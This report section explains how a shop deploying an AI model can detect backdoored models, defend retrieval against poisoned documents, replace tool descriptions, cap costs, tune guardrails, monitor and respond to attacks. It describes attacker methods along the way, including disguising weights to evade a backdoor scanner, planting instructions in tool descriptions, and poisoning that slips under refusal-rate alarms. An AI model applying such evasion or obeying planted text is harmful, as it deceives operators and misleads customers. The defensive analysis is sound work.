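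### Scanning a finished model

A shop that downloads a finished model usually cannot inspect the training data, but it can examine the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses three features of backdoors. First, backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, and the right prompt can make them reproduce fragments, including the trigger. Second, a trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output unusually predictable. Third, part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. The scanner collects text that the model reproduces, picks out recurring fragments and ranks them by how much they behave like triggers.

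*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor always produced the same output, with no false alarms among 13 clean models. The scanner also found a working trigger in most of the six models that wrote varied insecure code.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time. The base-rate problem also applies. If one model in a thousand on a public site had a backdoor, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 11 false alarms for every backdoor caught.

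The scanner needs the model's files, so the shop cannot use it on a rented model. It also cannot repair a flagged model, and AI News notes that the main option is to discard it.

When a backdoor's trigger has a theme, a search may find hints of the trigger without proving that the backdoor exists. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search on a model whose backdoor responded to lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The search found a group of prompts about playing an old-fashioned character, but none of them set off the backdoor.

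Attackers can also prepare for a scan. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looked for triggers in the weights without running the model, and recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. When the attacker left the scanned layers out of the training and then disguised them, the method recovered none of 16 triggers. Disguising those layers with random noise did not weaken the backdoor.

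Another defence is to ask the model direct questions and have a second model check the answers. When Draganov and colleagues tried this on their pro-Reagan models, the second model flagged a problem in every test, but it also did so in 30% of tests on an unpoisoned model. The method worked much less well when the bias needed a trigger.

Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites two results that are more promising, both from controlled tests. In one, a specialised form of training improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. In the other, a simple classifier used the model's internal activity to detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Such a classifier could help an operator who does not know the trigger.

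### Protecting retrieved documents

The 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues that tested blocker documents against RAG systems also tested seven defences. Two filter out documents, one by perplexity and the other by the size of their embeddings. Paraphrasing rewords the customer's question before the search. RobustRAG has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers. InstructRAG asks the model to explain how the documents support its answer, and to ignore them if they don't help. AstuteRAG has the model write down what it already knows and merge this with the documents. TrustRAG groups similar documents, removes suspicious groups, and lets the model answer from the rest and its own knowledge.

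The table gives attack success rates on one standard collection. The attacker wanted either a particular false answer or a refusal.

| Defence | False answer, direct order | False answer, plausible text | Refusal, direct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 88% | 85% |
| Perplexity filter | 94% | 89% | 85% |
| Embedding-size filter | 94% | 89% | 85% |
| Paraphrasing | 93% | 83% | 88% |
| InstructRAG | 41% | 62% | 7% |
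| AstuteRAG | 42% | 69% | 8% |
| RobustRAG | 28% | 26% | 53% |
| TrustRAG | 3% | 4% | 1% |

The two filters had no effect. TrustRAG stopped nearly all attacks, but its accuracy was usually more than 20% below that of an undefended system not under attack. According to its logs, it often removed all five retrieved documents even when all were harmless. The loss of accuracy was especially clear in the expanded collections, where many documents contained the correct answer. The grouping step probably flagged their agreement as a coordinated attack.

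InstructRAG, AstuteRAG and TrustRAG also rely on what the model learned in training. That works for the benchmark's questions, many of which are general knowledge. It would not help the customer with the used kettle, because no model has learned this shop's returns policy from the web. RobustRAG suits the shop better because it does not rely on the model having learned the answer, but it needs several good documents on the subject.

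The shop could write those documents itself. With five extra correct texts per question, the success rate of the plausible-text attack fell from 88% to 50%, and with 30 it fell to 20%. On a collection of web pages, the rate was still 44% with 30 extra texts. The researchers knew which questions the attacker had chosen, and they began each added text with the exact question, as attackers do. A shop can do this for its most common questions, but not for every question a customer might ask.

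A newer detector, described in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), catches over 90% of attacks on most models, and its operator can bring the false-alarm rate below 10%. These are the best results from different settings, so one setting may not achieve both. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, a shop that receives 100,000 questions a day would get about 10,000 false alarms a day. The detector can often identify the answer that the attacker wanted, which may make it more useful for investigating attacks than for filtering them automatically.

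Filtering documents after the search may also come too late. In tests on a small model, *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) found that it helped only marginally, even when the filter had correct labels for the poisoned documents. The search favoured simple, confident text. High-quality documents made up 60% of one collection but only 6% of the search results.

Researchers sometimes measure false alarms on the wrong data. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) re-examines a detector meant to catch agents leaking data because of a planted memory. The detector's original false-alarm rate came from sessions that contained an attack. In a new test on ordinary sessions, it flagged every session in which the agent read its memory before sending something, which is a normal use of memory.

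### Replacing tool descriptions

A model chooses tools by their descriptions, without seeing their code, so a supplier can plant instructions or exaggerated praise in a description. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the supplier's description with one generated from the code. The software first finds the code that the tool can run and removes the rest. It also deletes the programmers' comments, shortens names to 20 characters and removes words of praise, because an attacker could use any of these to persuade a model. A language model then describes what the code does. Finally, an agent tests the description's claims by carrying out small tasks, and the software drops any claim that fails.

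The researchers tried this on 52 real tools. Agents completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the original descriptions and an average of 87.7% with the new ones. This is a rise of 3.6 percentage points, which the paper reports as a 4.3% improvement relative to the original rate. Half of the tasks were based on the new descriptions, which may have slightly favoured those descriptions. Producing each description with a commercial model cost between 1 and 11 cents, and the cost of running the agents rose by only 0.3%. None of the harmful or exaggerated wording from seven known attacks survived in the new descriptions.

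Ye and colleagues then had a language model rename parts of the code over 15 rounds to make a tool sound better than an otherwise identical competitor. Agents chose the renamed tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The researchers call the defence resilient because the rate did not rise steadily from round to round. But an attacker could simply publish the version that scored 67.4%. That score may be partly luck, since each round used only 12 tools.

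TRUSTDESC needs the source code, so it cannot check tools that run on a supplier's own servers. It assumes the code itself is not malicious. It also does not cover the tools' results, so an instruction in a courier's delivery note could still reach the assistant.

### Limits on a running assistant

Operators can contain attacks that lengthen answers by limiting the tokens, time and tool calls for each request. In the earlier cost example, a planted puzzle that affected 5% of questions raised the shop's bill for 100,000 daily answers from $800 to $1,760. With normal answers of 800 tokens and a limit of 4,000, the average answer takes

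0.95 × 800 + 0.05 × 4,000 = 960 tokens

and the bill is $960. This protects the shop's budget but not its customers, because the affected questions may now end without an answer. A limit can also cut off legitimate work. Problems from a mathematics competition took more than 9,000 tokens in the tests described earlier, so a tutoring service could not use the same limit as a kettle shop.

The operator therefore needs a fallback that does not depend on the model, such as a link to the returns page or a transfer to staff. In this example, transfers would send 5,000 customers a day to staff, so the shop would probably have to use the link.

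The operator can protect the system prompt by requiring a second person to approve each change and by running a fixed set of test questions before it takes effect. xAI promised stricter review in May 2025, but a software update still restored Grok's old instructions that July. The review has to cover every program that helps assemble the prompt, as well as the text that staff normally edit. The case for all these measures rests on arithmetic and ordinary engineering practice, not on experiments with poisoned assistants.

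### How strict should a guardrail be?

A guardrail typically scores each reply on how likely it is to be toxic and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more toxic replies but also more harmless ones. Suppose an assistant writes 100,000 replies a day, 100 of them toxic. The rates in this table are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Setting | Toxic replies caught | Harmless replies wrongly blocked | Toxic replies shown | Harmless replies blocked per day |
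|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 70% | 0.1% | 30 | 100 |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 10 | 999 |
| Strict | 98% | 5% | 2 | 4,995 |

Tightening the filter from loose to medium blocks about 45 more harmless replies for each extra toxic one, and tightening it from medium to strict blocks about 500 more for each. The safety filter that Si and colleagues tested on real chatbots showed the same kind of trade-off.

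The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Let p be the probability that a reply is toxic, H the harm if a customer sees a toxic reply, and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile on average if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

If a toxic reply is 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, the shop should block any reply with more than a 1% chance of being toxic. A good fallback answer makes a needless refusal less harmful, which justifies a stricter setting. But a stricter setting also makes it easier for an attacker to cause false alarms.

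### Watching for changes

Microsoft recommends monitoring models in use and fixing problems quickly, but gives no measurements of how well either works. An operator could track the refusal rate, the length of answers and a toxicity score. Suppose the shop's assistant normally refuses 2% of its 100,000 daily questions, or 2,000. If refusals are independent, the standard deviation of the daily number is

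√(100,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 44

An alarm set three standard deviations above normal, at about 2,130 refusals, would rarely go off by chance. It would go off at once if the refusal rate rose to 3%. But a planted review that blocks 100 questions a day about one kettle would raise the total only to about 2,100, which is too low to trigger the alarm.

Counting refusals separately for each product would reveal the problem but cause more false alarms. If the shop tracks 500 products and each alarm goes off by chance one day in a thousand, the staff will get a false alarm every other day on average.

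A false answer that is polite, of normal length and not a refusal would not show up in any of these figures, so the operator has to check the content. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) mentions a method from the medical study by Alber and colleagues for flagging implausible claims by comparing a model's output with a database of established biomedical relations. The shop could more simply compare every phone number and returns deadline in an answer with its own records, but this works only for facts it has on file.

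### After an attack

When the shop discovers a false answer, its staff should first remove the planted document from the search but keep a copy with its date and author, which may lead them to other documents from the same account. In real incidents, this step worked quickly for DuckDuckGo's answer about the president, but archived copies of fake support numbers show that removing one document may not be enough.

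Poison in training data is harder to trace. Poison Fountain generates new text for every request, so a developer cannot find its output by searching for copies of a known document. The team that studied it had to rely on the web archive's records of where each page came from. Such records may therefore be worth keeping for investigations, even if they never prevent an attack.

The next step is to roll back to an earlier version of the document store, the system prompt or the model. This is standard advice rather than a tested defence against poisoning, and it works only if the earlier version is clean. If a backdoor entered during pretraining, every later version of that model may contain it, and the shop would have to switch to another model. The shop should also clear anything an agent saved to its memory during the attack.

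The shop can notify the customers it misled only if it has recorded which documents went into which answers. Otherwise, it can only publish a general notice, which many of them will never see. However, keeping such a record reduces customers' privacy, because it links them to their questions.

Correcting the false claim is the defence with the best experimental support, but participants in the studies described earlier received the correction in the same session as the claim. The studies did not test corrections that arrive weeks later, after a customer has acted on the claim and repeated it to others.

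The staff also need to check that the assistant has stopped giving the false answer. If it still gave that answer one time in 20, they would have to ask the question 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it.
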